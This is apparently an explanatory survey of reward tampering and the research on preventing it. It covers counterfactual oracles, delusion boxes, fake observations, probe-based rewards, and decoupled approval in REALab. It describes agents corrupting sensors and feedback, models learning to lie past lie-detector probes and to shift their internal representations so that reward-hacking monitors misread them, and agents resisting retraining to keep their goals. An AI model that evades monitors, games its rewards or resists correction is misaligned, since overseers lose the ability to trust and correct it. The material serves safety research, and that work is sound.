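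In the second set-up, asking either parent would commit the standard agent to the doctor function, which offers little reward. If it doesn't ask, half the weight stays on the banker function, and going straight to the money has an expected reward of ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent can predict the answer, so it avoids asking. The correct function gives it no reward for the money and subtracts 0.1 for the move.

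In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It earns 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 if he says "banker" and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if he says "doctor", which averages 5.2. But in half of all cases the mother would have said something else, and the agent then earns −0.3, so its correct reward is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and earns 5.0. Both agents learned slowly here. One reason may be that the counterfactual agent would expect 4.9 from taking the money without asking, only 0.1 less than it earns by making the trip.

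These results depend on Armstrong and colleagues' decision, made before training, to treat the counterfactual process as correct and judge both agents by it. Nothing in the original example makes the mother a better adviser than the father. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent in the third set-up would earn its full 5.2, while the agent that asks the mother would earn ½ × 5.0 + ½ × (−0.5) = 2.25. The second set-up gives better evidence for the method because both parents would say "doctor", so the standard agent has avoided a correct answer that it could predict, whichever parent one trusts.

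The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the method, which is learning how parents respond to a child and working out what they would have said in a different situation. The agent's state combines one of 12 positions with one of three beliefs about its goal, which makes 36 states. The experimenters supplied the rules for changing these beliefs, including the conclusion that only the mother's answer counts. The agent then used Q-learning to find a good route through the grid.

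### Letting the counterfactual happen

Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, the question-answering system described earlier, needs less inference because its designers occasionally create the situation in which it has no influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) analyses it under the pessimistic assumptions that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the system from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximizing system would always give such an answer.

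In their version, the coin toss becomes an erasure, a random event that occurs with a small probability and hides the answer for good. An automated judge then waits to see what happens and rewards the system for accuracy. Without an erasure, the system shuts down with its reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. When F is the quantity to predict and o is the system's answer, a suitable reward is

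−(F − o)² if there is an erasure, and 0 otherwise.

The scoring rule is proper, which means the system gets the best expected score by stating the expected value of F. Since only erasures count, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. That value doesn't depend on what the system answers, so the system can't improve its score by making a prediction come true. The system also gains nothing by persuading people to release it, because the episode has already ended with a reward of zero when they read the answer.

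*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also draws the oracle as a twin network. The oracle's reward depends on the state of the world in which nobody reads its answer, and the diagram has no arrow from the actual state to the reward. With a counterfactual reward function, the agent's reward depends on actual states, because the agent is supposed to change the world, and only the goal comes from the counterfactual side.

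Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i earns 26 − i. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, because it continued to predict what would have happened without publication. A system rewarded for accurate published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for this company, which would be exactly right, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's published predictions are less accurate, but it has no incentive to move the market.

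For some questions, the counterfactual answer is more useful. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks hope their response to the forecast will make it false. An oracle that predicts what would happen without its warning tells them what they need to prevent.

The design moves much of the difficulty to the automated judge, which has to be immune to manipulation and able to grade every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the judge receives the result. The system learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, people have to ask a hundred questions, on average, for each one that improves the system.

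People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer, which may influence the outcome. The same problem would arise if several companies ran separate oracles on the same market, each with its own random erasures, because people could still read the other companies' predictions after an erasure at one company.

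In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the planning world, the deliberately inaccurate model that his agents use to choose actions, so people can read every answer. However, the system no longer gets real examples of what happens when a prediction goes unread, and has to rely on its model instead.

### Choosing the safe policy

How well an agent can do by maximizing a counterfactual reward function is limited by the feedback its safe policy would have received. An obvious safe policy is to do nothing, as in the envelope example. This works if people would have stated their wishes anyway. In the rocks-and-diamonds game, however, the user corrects the reward function only when the agent visits her. If the safe policy were to stand still, the initial function would never have been corrected, and the counterfactual agent would collect rocks.

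The safe policy therefore has to obtain feedback, and doing so influences the feedback. Asking too many questions would irritate the user and change their answers, and even a single question can suggest its own answer. The advantage over an ordinary learning agent is that the questions aren't optimized to elicit high-reward answers, so any bias comes from the designers' wording.

As with any uninfluenceable process, the designers also have to define in advance what counts as asking and answering. A loose definition can leave the counterfactual agent with the wrong goal, although the agent can't exploit it, because its own conversations don't determine its goal.

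### Learning what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues argue that counterfactual reward functions avoid the likelihood problem of direct learning. An agent can't observe what the user really wants, but it can observe how the implemented reward function changes after particular events, so it can learn the mechanism behind the updates. This requires the mechanism to work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy.

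A user who follows a written checklist when she updates the function might meet this condition. A user whose habits and opinions have changed during a year of working with the agent is less likely to. The agent's recent data then come from a user who is different from who she would have been under the safe policy, and the actual and counterfactual worlds differ more the longer the agent runs. An agent that wrongly predicts the actual state soon observes its mistake, but it can't correct errors about the counterfactual world this way because it never observes that world.

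Such errors may leave the agent with the wrong goal, but they don't give it an incentive to tamper if the designers follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice in their work on indifference. They advise doing the calculation with the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is inaccurate. The agent then expects no gain from trying to influence its goal, because by its own estimate its actions can't change that goal.

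The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. For each policy it considers, the agent has to simulate two episodes and infer the hidden facts that connect them. With a thousand candidate policies and a hundred samples for each, this comes to 200,000 simulated episodes for a single action. Practical planning algorithms don't try every policy, but they would still have to model a second world that the agent never enters.

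### Corrections that would not have happened

Suppose a cleaning robot's safe policy is to stay on its charging dock and accept whatever instructions people give it there. The robot actually cleans the house and scratches a wooden floor, so the owner adds a penalty for scratches. Under the safe policy, there would have been no scratches and no penalty, so the robot ignores the new rule. It may correctly predict that the owner dislikes scratches, but it is scored by the reward function she would have installed under the safe policy, not by what she wants. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual agents may ignore real updates in this way.

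This is a serious defect, because people make many corrections only after they have seen what a system does. The property that protects the agent's goal from manipulation also stops these corrections from changing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say their version is not useful if people want actual control over the agent.

They propose another method for that purpose, which they call a causal counterfactual. In the concert example, the robot earns +1 for serving one of the few attendees whom a human has checked and found old enough, and −1 for serving one whom the human has checked and found too young. All other drinks earn nothing. The robot can't influence whom the human checks or how old the attendees are, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. It usually can't tell who has been checked, so it has to treat each customer as though the human's verdict might count.

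In general, the method replaces an event that the agent can influence, such as a human decision, with rarer events that it can't influence and can't distinguish from the original. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the human decision is certain, the agent maximizes the reward function that the decision selects. Real decisions therefore control the agent, but it gains nothing by causing them. The designers have to find suitable replacement events, and at least one of these must remain possible whatever happens. As with other indifference methods, the agent has no reason to keep the channel for human decisions working.

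The hybrid that Everitt and colleagues propose for direct learning works here too. The robot's owner can replace its learning process, and her penalty for scratches then takes effect, but the robot no longer plans for corrections.

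## What if the agent corrupts what the reward function sees?

The designs so far score states of the world, as though the reward function had direct access to the rocks and diamonds. A real reward function receives camera images, GPS readings or text, which an agent may be able to fake.

Everitt and colleagues write the observation at time t as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ). The parameter Θᴼₜ specifies the observation function, which determines how task-relevant features appear in the observation. Some variation in this function is normal. For example, a robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns its head. Input tampering means pushing the observation function outside the range the designers intended.

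The definition refers to task-relevant features because a sensor can work normally and still mislead about them. If an agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, the camera still works, but the image no longer indicates how many real diamonds there are. This relationship between the image and the real diamonds is also harder to test than a reward function, because engineers can run the function on any input but can't feed a state of the world into a camera.

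### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the program can rewrite the next observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau asked how four types of agent would use the box.

| Agent | What gives it utility | How it uses the box |
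|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Feeds itself the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because its own program can't teach it about the world |

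Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, believes with probability p that the box exists, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but the agent leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), because the agent could at best earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, if r is 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

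Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the early version of current-RF optimization, wouldn't prevent the agent from corrupting its observations. If the agent's present utility function scores observations, it scores a fake observation as highly as a real one.

The box is an abstraction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed more realistic test environments in which the box would be a natural part of the world. In a rich physics simulation, for example, an agent might be able to alter the light waves around itself.

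### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues added a simple delusion box to a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds game, which has one diamond and one rock. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of its position. The reward function receives the same view and rewards diamonds in the latest view of the goal area.

Two special squares alter the agent's view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent earns the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where its view is full of diamonds even if it hasn't delivered the real one.

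In the influence diagram, the agent's first action affects its reward along the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. The action changes the observation function, which changes the observation, which determines the reward. The path doesn't pass through the reward function's parameters, so protecting those parameters doesn't block it.

### When the agent needs to see

The same diagram also gives the agent a reason not to tamper. The agent uses O₂ to choose A₂, which affects later rewards, so a false observation can lead it to choose badly. This deters tampering as long as the agent needs information that false observations would hide. In the gridworld, an agent that remembers the way to the goal area needs very little of that information.

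The restraint is weaker if the reward function has its own sensors. The agent can cover the reward function's camera and still see as well as before. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is in a similar position because its reward is a separate part of the observation. The agent can overwrite that part and keep the rest, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. A separate camera may be harder to reach, but an agent that reaches it has more to gain from corrupting it.

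Sharing sensors may also only delay tampering. Ring and Orseau consider agents that need information to survive because the environment can modify or delete their programs. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that receives only the latest view can't distinguish a taped picture of a diamond from a real one. What Everitt and colleagues call a history-based reward function receives the complete record of actions and observations, so it could, for instance, exclude diamonds that appear after the agent visits the picture square. They show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering.

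The proof constructs the reward function from the policy. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each possible record. The reward function compares every action in the record with the prescribed one and gives reward only if they all match. The agent then gets the most reward by following the policy, which does the task. In the gridworld, the function would give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and stops. An agent that goes to collect fake diamonds has already departed from these moves, so it gets no reward for the fakes.

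This gives designers little practical help, because they must already have the policy before they can write the function, and they could then just run the policy. Designers usually want a function that detects success, so that the agent can search for a good way to achieve it. Such a function has to measure success from observations that the agent can influence.

In a random or unfamiliar environment, a reliable policy will typically exist only if the observations contain some information about the task. History-based rewards also don't protect the reward function, because the original function can't penalize an agent that has replaced it. To address this, designers would have to combine history-based rewards with a method such as current-RF optimization.

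### Rewarding beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes computing reward from what the agent believes about the world. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and the utility function scores the model's estimate of the hidden state. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief.

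Fake observations don't improve such a belief if the model accounts for the faking. For example, an agent that has taped a diamond to its lens knows that the tape is why it sees one. The forged report in direct learning was similar, except that the designers had to write the likelihood by hand, whereas here the agent can learn how its sensors work by experimenting with them.

Hibbard demonstrates the idea with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new value of s follows a fixed rule based on the previous r and v, but has a 1% chance of being reversed. The agent can observe s and v, or replace both with values of its choice. It earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses r, which it never observes.

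If the agent leaves its observations unaltered and has a correct model, it always knows r, because it saw the same value in s one step earlier. After it replaces one observation, it has to predict s from the rule, so its next guess is only 99% reliable. If it keeps replacing observations, the random reversals accumulate and its accuracy falls towards 50%. Hibbard proves that the agent won't use its delusion box, because its expected utility depends on how accurately it can estimate r.

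He offers two such examples but no general proof. The agent's reason to keep observing also depends on chance, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and loses nothing by blinding itself. The designers also have to describe what they want before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only if the learned model contains exactly one such variable. For a real task, a description of, say, a person's health would have to match something in the model. A wrong model can also cause more basic failures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

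### When the same belief has different numbers

A reward function receives a belief as a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the predictive model that produced them. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two models that list the states in opposite orders. Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, state 2 that it is elsewhere, and the reward equals the first number in the list.

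| Predictive model | Its code for 90% confidence in state 1 | Reward | What the agent should do for more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | Put the diamond in the goal area |
| Updated | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | Keep the diamond out of the goal area |

The agent's confidence and the reward function are the same in both rows, but the update has reversed the agent's goal. Such a change could come from the agent tampering with its model or from ordinary further training. Either way, it creates the same kind of time-inconsistency as a change of reward function.

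A TI-considering agent, which plans for how its later selves will act, has a reason to preserve its predictive model. It may therefore resist training that would make its predictions more accurate. Or it could allow the update and change its reward function to match, so that the function reads the second number instead of the first.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence later models if the reward function is fixed, the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent ignores anything it might learn about the world from a future model. But this doesn't keep the code stable. If training reverses the numbers, the agent pursues the reversed goal from the next step, so the designers have to check the reward function whenever they update the model.

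### What the reward function has to be able to read

Removing the incentive to tamper with the model doesn't ensure that the agent does the task. The agent's beliefs must also represent progress on the task, and the reward function must score those beliefs correctly. If the reward function wrongly scores some beliefs as success, the agent can get reward by entering those belief states.

The observations must sometimes reveal the truth as well. Training a model to predict observations teaches it to track the real diamond only if the diamond's position could affect later observations. The gridworld meets this condition, since the view is accurate at first and the agent can clear its lens by adding a fifth picture. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict every later observation without tracking the diamond. The designers can encourage the agent to seek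 revealing observations by rewarding it only when its beliefs make clear that the task is complete.

### Rewards from inside language models

The activations of a large language model, the numbers computed inside the network, contain information about things like whether a claim is true, even though the model doesn't usually list probabilities for states of the world. A probe is a small classifier that extracts this information. Researchers have begun to use probes in training, which tests whether a probe's readings stay accurate when the model can benefit from changing them.

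*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims, the model retracted or corrected them, and other probes scored the results. The scoring probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims, though much of this reduction came from inserting corrections into the answers and choosing the best of 32 attempts. Without those two steps, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims.

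The scoring probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so the training had not made them unreliable. Prasad and colleagues caution that optimizing beyond their 360 training steps might change this. A frozen copy also resembles a separate camera, because the trained model loses nothing if the copy misjudges its text.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show how this can go wrong. They used a lie-detecting probe to help label training data, assigning a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. If a model couldn't tell which lies would escape detection, lying would have a higher expected value than telling the truth only if the detection rate q were below 1/3, where 2(1 − q) − q > 1. But when models were trained on scores for their own sampled answers, they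 learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed, and lied in over 85% of responses once the detection rate fell below about 70%.

More sensitive detectors led to mostly honest models. A strong penalty for departing from the model's initial behaviour had the same effect, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers, and so couldn't try out lies of their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

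A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimization. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties based on probes often failed to stop models from exploiting flaws in their tasks. Simulated monitors that made random errors did as well or better, even when less accurate, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. With real probes, models first found outputs that the probe already misjudged before training. Later, their internal representations also shifted so that the probe misread them, much as the reversed code misleads a belief-based reward function.

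*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training can improve a model's score on a probe. The model can produce different outputs, or it can represent the same output differently. Training can directly cause the second if gradients, the signals that adjust the model's weights, pass through the probe's score. In the paper's reward-hacking experiments, passing gradients through the probe substantially degraded the original probe, even when it suppressed the hacking. Without these gradients, the probe remained largely reliable. But Wong and colleagues found that representations shifted even with ordinary reward penalties, which don't send gradients through the probe, so blocking the gradients doesn't guarantee that representations stay the same.

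In most of Fel and colleagues' settings, a new linear probe could recover information that the old one had lost. In some cases the information remained only in a more complicated, nonlinear form. Training a new probe requires fresh examples with correct labels, so the designers still need an independent way to find out what the model did.

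## Does feedback on actions not taken remove the incentive?

An agent that corrupts its supervisor's ratings can still learn the right behaviour from them if the corruption raises every rating by the same amount, because the better action still has the higher rating. In standard RL, the corruption doesn't raise all ratings equally. An agent that tampers receives an inflated rating for tampering, which counts in favour of tampering again.

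Decoupled approval removes the link between the action an agent takes and the action it gets feedback on. Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind presented the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from the rating. The agent needs no model of the world and no theory of how people reveal their goals, so engineers can add the method to ordinary training algorithms.

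### When any corruption is possible

The idea of learning about one situation while in another comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives every state a true reward and a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the robot also observes a reward of 0.6 when it bakes cakes. At least two explanations fit these observations.

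| Explanation | True reward for showering | True reward for baking |
|---|---|---|
| The shower reading is false and the baking reading is correct | 0 | 0.6 |
| The shower reading is correct and the baking reading is false | 1 | 0.4 |

The robot observes the same rewards under either explanation, so it can't learn from more experience which one is right. For each activity, the two possible true rewards add up to 1, so any change in policy that earns the robot more under one explanation earns it equally less under the other. The robot earns 0.6 less per step than it could have if it always showers and the shower reading is false, or if it always bakes and the shower reading is correct. If it divides its time equally, it earns 0.3 less in both cases, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

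Everitt and colleagues prove that this result holds generally. For every environment, there is another with the same observed rewards in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r. If the designers can't rule out any reward function or any form of corruption, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. A learning agent therefore needs some assumption about how its feedback can go wrong.

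An agent can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Suppose it knows that at most two states are corrupt, can move freely between states, and has many good states to choose from. In the worst case, it can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it can lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step.

This is true even of an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. Such an agent eventually settles on the state whose reading seems most promising. But the same readings could come from an environment in which that state is the worst and the state with the lowest reading is the best. Only those two states would need to be corrupt. So treating feedback as evidence, as direct learning does, doesn't help unless the agent can find out which evidence to trust.

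### Asking from somewhere else

The robot can't easily detect that the shower's reward is false because it learns that reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-aggrandising", since nothing contradicts their false readings. In what they call decoupled RL, an agent in one state can also learn the rewards of other states. For example, the robot can learn about the states a person's choice would lead to by observing that choice, or about a distant situation by hearing a story.

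Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify anything the agent learns there, but nothing it learns in the other state.

| | Learned in state 1 | Learned in state 2 | Possible true rewards for states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled RL | State 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

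The decoupled agent receives the same report in both states. The report could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. If the two reports had disagreed, the agent couldn't have told which was correct. In general, when at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote among reports from more than 2q other states, or from a single state that the designers have made secure.

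This proves that learning is possible but doesn't provide a practical method. The agent in the proof moves at random until it has received feedback about every state from every other state. The published bound on how long this takes includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2D, where D is the expected number of steps by the best route between the two states furthest apart. With four actions and a D of ten, that factor alone exceeds a trillion.

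The result assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives feedback, not on what the feedback is about. Everitt and colleagues consider this plausible for faulty sensors, but less so for a supervisor who is irrational or misjudges certain situations. Decoupled approval relies on a similar assumption.

### Rating actions before anyone takes them

Decoupled approval also draws on Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose the action that a supervisor would rate most highly. Unlike reward, approval takes an action's later consequences into account. In chess, a reward for winning arrives at the end of the game, but a strong player can say right away that a move is bad. An agent that learns from such ratings can pick the action with the highest expected approval at each step, without adding up future approval.

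In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano (2016) suggested a procedure in which one learning algorithm proposes an action. The system carries out the action 99% of the time, and nobody scores it. The other 1% of the time, a second algorithm decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge as good or bad, and the system discards the proposed action and asks for a new one.

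The proposing algorithm learns only from proposals that the operator has scored, and the system never carries those out, so an action can't improve its own score through its effects on the world. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses the same kind of separation, because people never read the answers that train it.

The supervisor could instead rate every action just before the agent takes it. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to explain their own design, decoupled approval. Even if the agent then tampers, it has already received an honest rating of tampering. But the agent has to wait for the supervisor at every step. In decoupled approval, the agent can act immediately and the supervisor can rate the query later, because the queried action is drawn independently of the action that might corrupt the rating.

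Everitt and colleagues had the agent learn about randomly chosen states. Decoupled approval instead asks about the agent's current state and draws the query from nearly the same policy as the action, so the supervisor's effort goes to choices the agent faces and is likely to make.

### A decision process with corruptible feedback

The theory uses a variant of the Markov decision process called a corrupt-feedback MDP, which *REALab* introduced because the standard version takes secure feedback for granted. Each step has four parts:

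1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends a query k.
2. The supervisor has a true answer to the query, written δ(s, k).
3. The action moves the world to a new state s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where the corruption function c may alter the answer.

When the feedback is approval, the query is an action, and δ(s, k₁) is greater than δ(s, k₂) if the supervisor would prefer the agent to take k₁ rather than k₂ in state s. Standard RL is the special case in which the answer is a reward and the agent always asks about the action it takes.

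In a causal graph of one step, the query k affects the agent's feedback along the path k → true answer → observed answer, and the action a affects it along a → s′ → observed answer. When the query and the action are the same, both paths start from the same node, so training gives the action credit for both the supervisor's opinion and the corruption. Decoupled approval makes the query and the action separate nodes and gives credit only to k. Since no path leads from k to s′, a query can't corrupt its own answer.

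The corruption function must also treat all queries alike. Uesato and colleagues assume that

c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′),

where d is the true answer and c(s′) is an offset that depends on the new state but not on the query. They give the example of a button that adds to the agent's score. Pressing it raises the rating the agent receives at that step, whichever action it asked about.

Their main example of an agent that needs this protection is a personal assistant that asks its user how satisfied she is. It could learn to make her easier to satisfy. The assumption would hold if the assistant raised all her ratings by the same amount, but it would fail if the assistant gave her a liking for one particular thing it does, because only her ratings of that thing would rise.

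### Ten to one

Uesato and colleagues analyse a problem with two actions, which one can think of as working and tampering. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the feedback. An agent that always asks for feedback on the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Now suppose the agent draws its query separately from its action, and let p be the probability that it tampers. Corruption adds an average of 10p to the feedback, whichever action the query is about. The average feedback is therefore 1 + 10p for queries about working and 10p for queries about tampering. Working scores 1 more on average, however often the agent tampers.

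To see how this affects learning, suppose the agent's policy has a single adjustable number z, and the agent tampers with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which increases with z. At z = 0, the agent tampers half the time, and the four combinations of action and query are equally likely.

| Action taken | Action the agent asks about | Feedback | Change in z, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
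| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average change is −0.25, so the agent becomes less likely to tamper. Only the first and last rows would apply to an agent that always asks about the action it took. Its average change would be +2.25, so that agent would become more likely to tamper.

### The policy-gradient algorithm

The numbers in the last column come from the policy gradient, a standard method that stores a policy as a set of parameters θ and adjusts them to make highly rated actions more likely. The decoupled version draws an action a and a query k independently from the policy, carries out a, and receives the possibly corrupted answer d̃ about k. It then updates the parameters:

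θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α sets the size of the update, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. The only change from the ordinary algorithm is that k replaces a.

The proof that corruption does no harm on average takes a few lines. Under the assumption, d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′), so the expected update, apart from the factor α, is

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

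One can separate the two factors in the last term because the corruption depends on a, the gradient depends on k, and the agent draws a and k independently. The gradient factor is zero:

sum over k of π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = sum over k of ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the queries add up to 1, so their total can't change. Only the term with the true approval remains, which is the same update the agent would receive if nobody could tamper.

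If a and k were the same action, this separation would fail, as it does in the coupled version of the example, because a high c(s′) would occur together with the gradient that makes tampering more likely.

The result holds on average, but individual updates can still push the agent in the wrong direction. The update in the last row of the table pushes it strongly towards tampering, and the row above cancels this out. Offsets of 10 also make a difference of 1 harder to detect, so corruption can slow learning even though it doesn't change the average direction. The agent also has the weaknesses of the ordinary policy gradient, which isn't guaranteed to find the best policy when the policy is a neural network.

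This proof doesn't require the supervisor to recognize tampering. She can rate a tampering action as if it had no effect on the feedback. This matters because supervisors may not know every way an agent could corrupt its feedback, and an approach that relies on penalizing tampering can fail as soon as the agent finds a form the supervisor overlooks.

### A hidden common cause

For Q-learning, the corresponding change is not enough. The agent stores a value Q(s, k) for each query, and since approval already includes later consequences, it simply moves this value towards the answer it receives:

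Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, k) + α × d̃

The agent then mostly takes and asks about the action with the highest value, but occasionally chooses at random. Uesato and colleagues tried this in the two-action problem, and the agent's values almost always favoured tampering.

This happens because the policy changes during training. When tampering has the higher value, the agent usually tampers and asks about tampering, and the answer is 10. Its occasional queries about working receive 11, so the value of working slowly rises. Once that value exceeds the value of tampering, the agent switches to working and asks mainly about working. The feedback is no longer corrupted, so the answer is now 1. The value of working drops sharply below that of tampering, and the cycle repeats.

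The policy is a common cause of the action and the query. At any one moment the two are independent, but across training the agent asks about tampering more often during periods when it tampers. Because of this confounding, queries about tampering receive more inflated answers, even though no query causes the inflation.

The remedy is an importance-sampling correction, which divides the size of each update by the probability that the agent would ask about that action. Suppose the agent asks about its preferred action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. It adjusts the preferred action's value 19 times as often, but the correction makes each adjustment to the other action's value 19 times as large, other things being equal. On average, each action's value then moves at the same rate towards that action's true approval plus the same amount of corruption.

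If β is this shared rate, the expected change in the gap between the values of two queries k₁ and k₂ is

β × [(δ(s, k₁) − δ(s, k₂)) − (Q(s, k₁) − Q(s, k₂))].

Because the corruption cancels, the gap moves towards the true difference in approval, which is 1 in the example. Uesato and colleagues prove that the gap converges to this difference with probability 1. Their proof assumes that the agent stores a separate value for each state and query and keeps a minimum probability of asking about every action.

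They ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action problem with random starting values.

| Algorithm | Runs that favoured working on more than 80% of steps |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, asking about the action taken | 0% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
| Policy gradient, asking about the action taken | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |

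The uncorrected algorithm often learned to work if its starting values made tampering unlikely. The decoupled policy gradient rarely failed, and only when its starting values favoured tampering so strongly that the agent hardly ever tried anything else.

In a broader test, Uesato and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. In every environment, the decoupled policy gradient earned at least 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the ratings. The version that received ratings of the actions it took reached that level in 35% of them.

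The corrected and uncorrected Q-learning agents receive the same kind of feedback and differ only in the size of their updates, but one learns to work and the other learns to tamper. A causal influence diagram of the objective would be the same for both. Designers who want a guarantee about what an agent learns therefore have to analyse the learning algorithm as well as the objective.

### Apples and movable blocks

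REALab is a harder test because its agents are neural networks that see a three-dimensional world from a first-person view. Feedback passes through a register made of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes the feedback's value. If the agent pushes or throws the "offset" block, it corrupts the feedback at the next step, while moving the "base" block corrupts the feedback at all later steps.

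In the main task, small apples worth 1 lie in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the agent earns the most by collecting the small ones first. The blocks play no part in this task.

Uesato and colleagues compared the number written to the register with the number the agent read from it. They counted an episode as involving tampering if the two numbers differed by more than 10 at any point. They trained two copies of each agent from different random starting points and measured the results over 5,000 episodes.

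The supervisor's approval ratings came from another neural network. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks, then used its estimates of each action's value as the ratings. Moving the blocks gave this agent no advantage, so its tampering rate also measures how often tampering happens by accident.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
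| Standard RL, rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval of its own actions | 26% | 9.5 |
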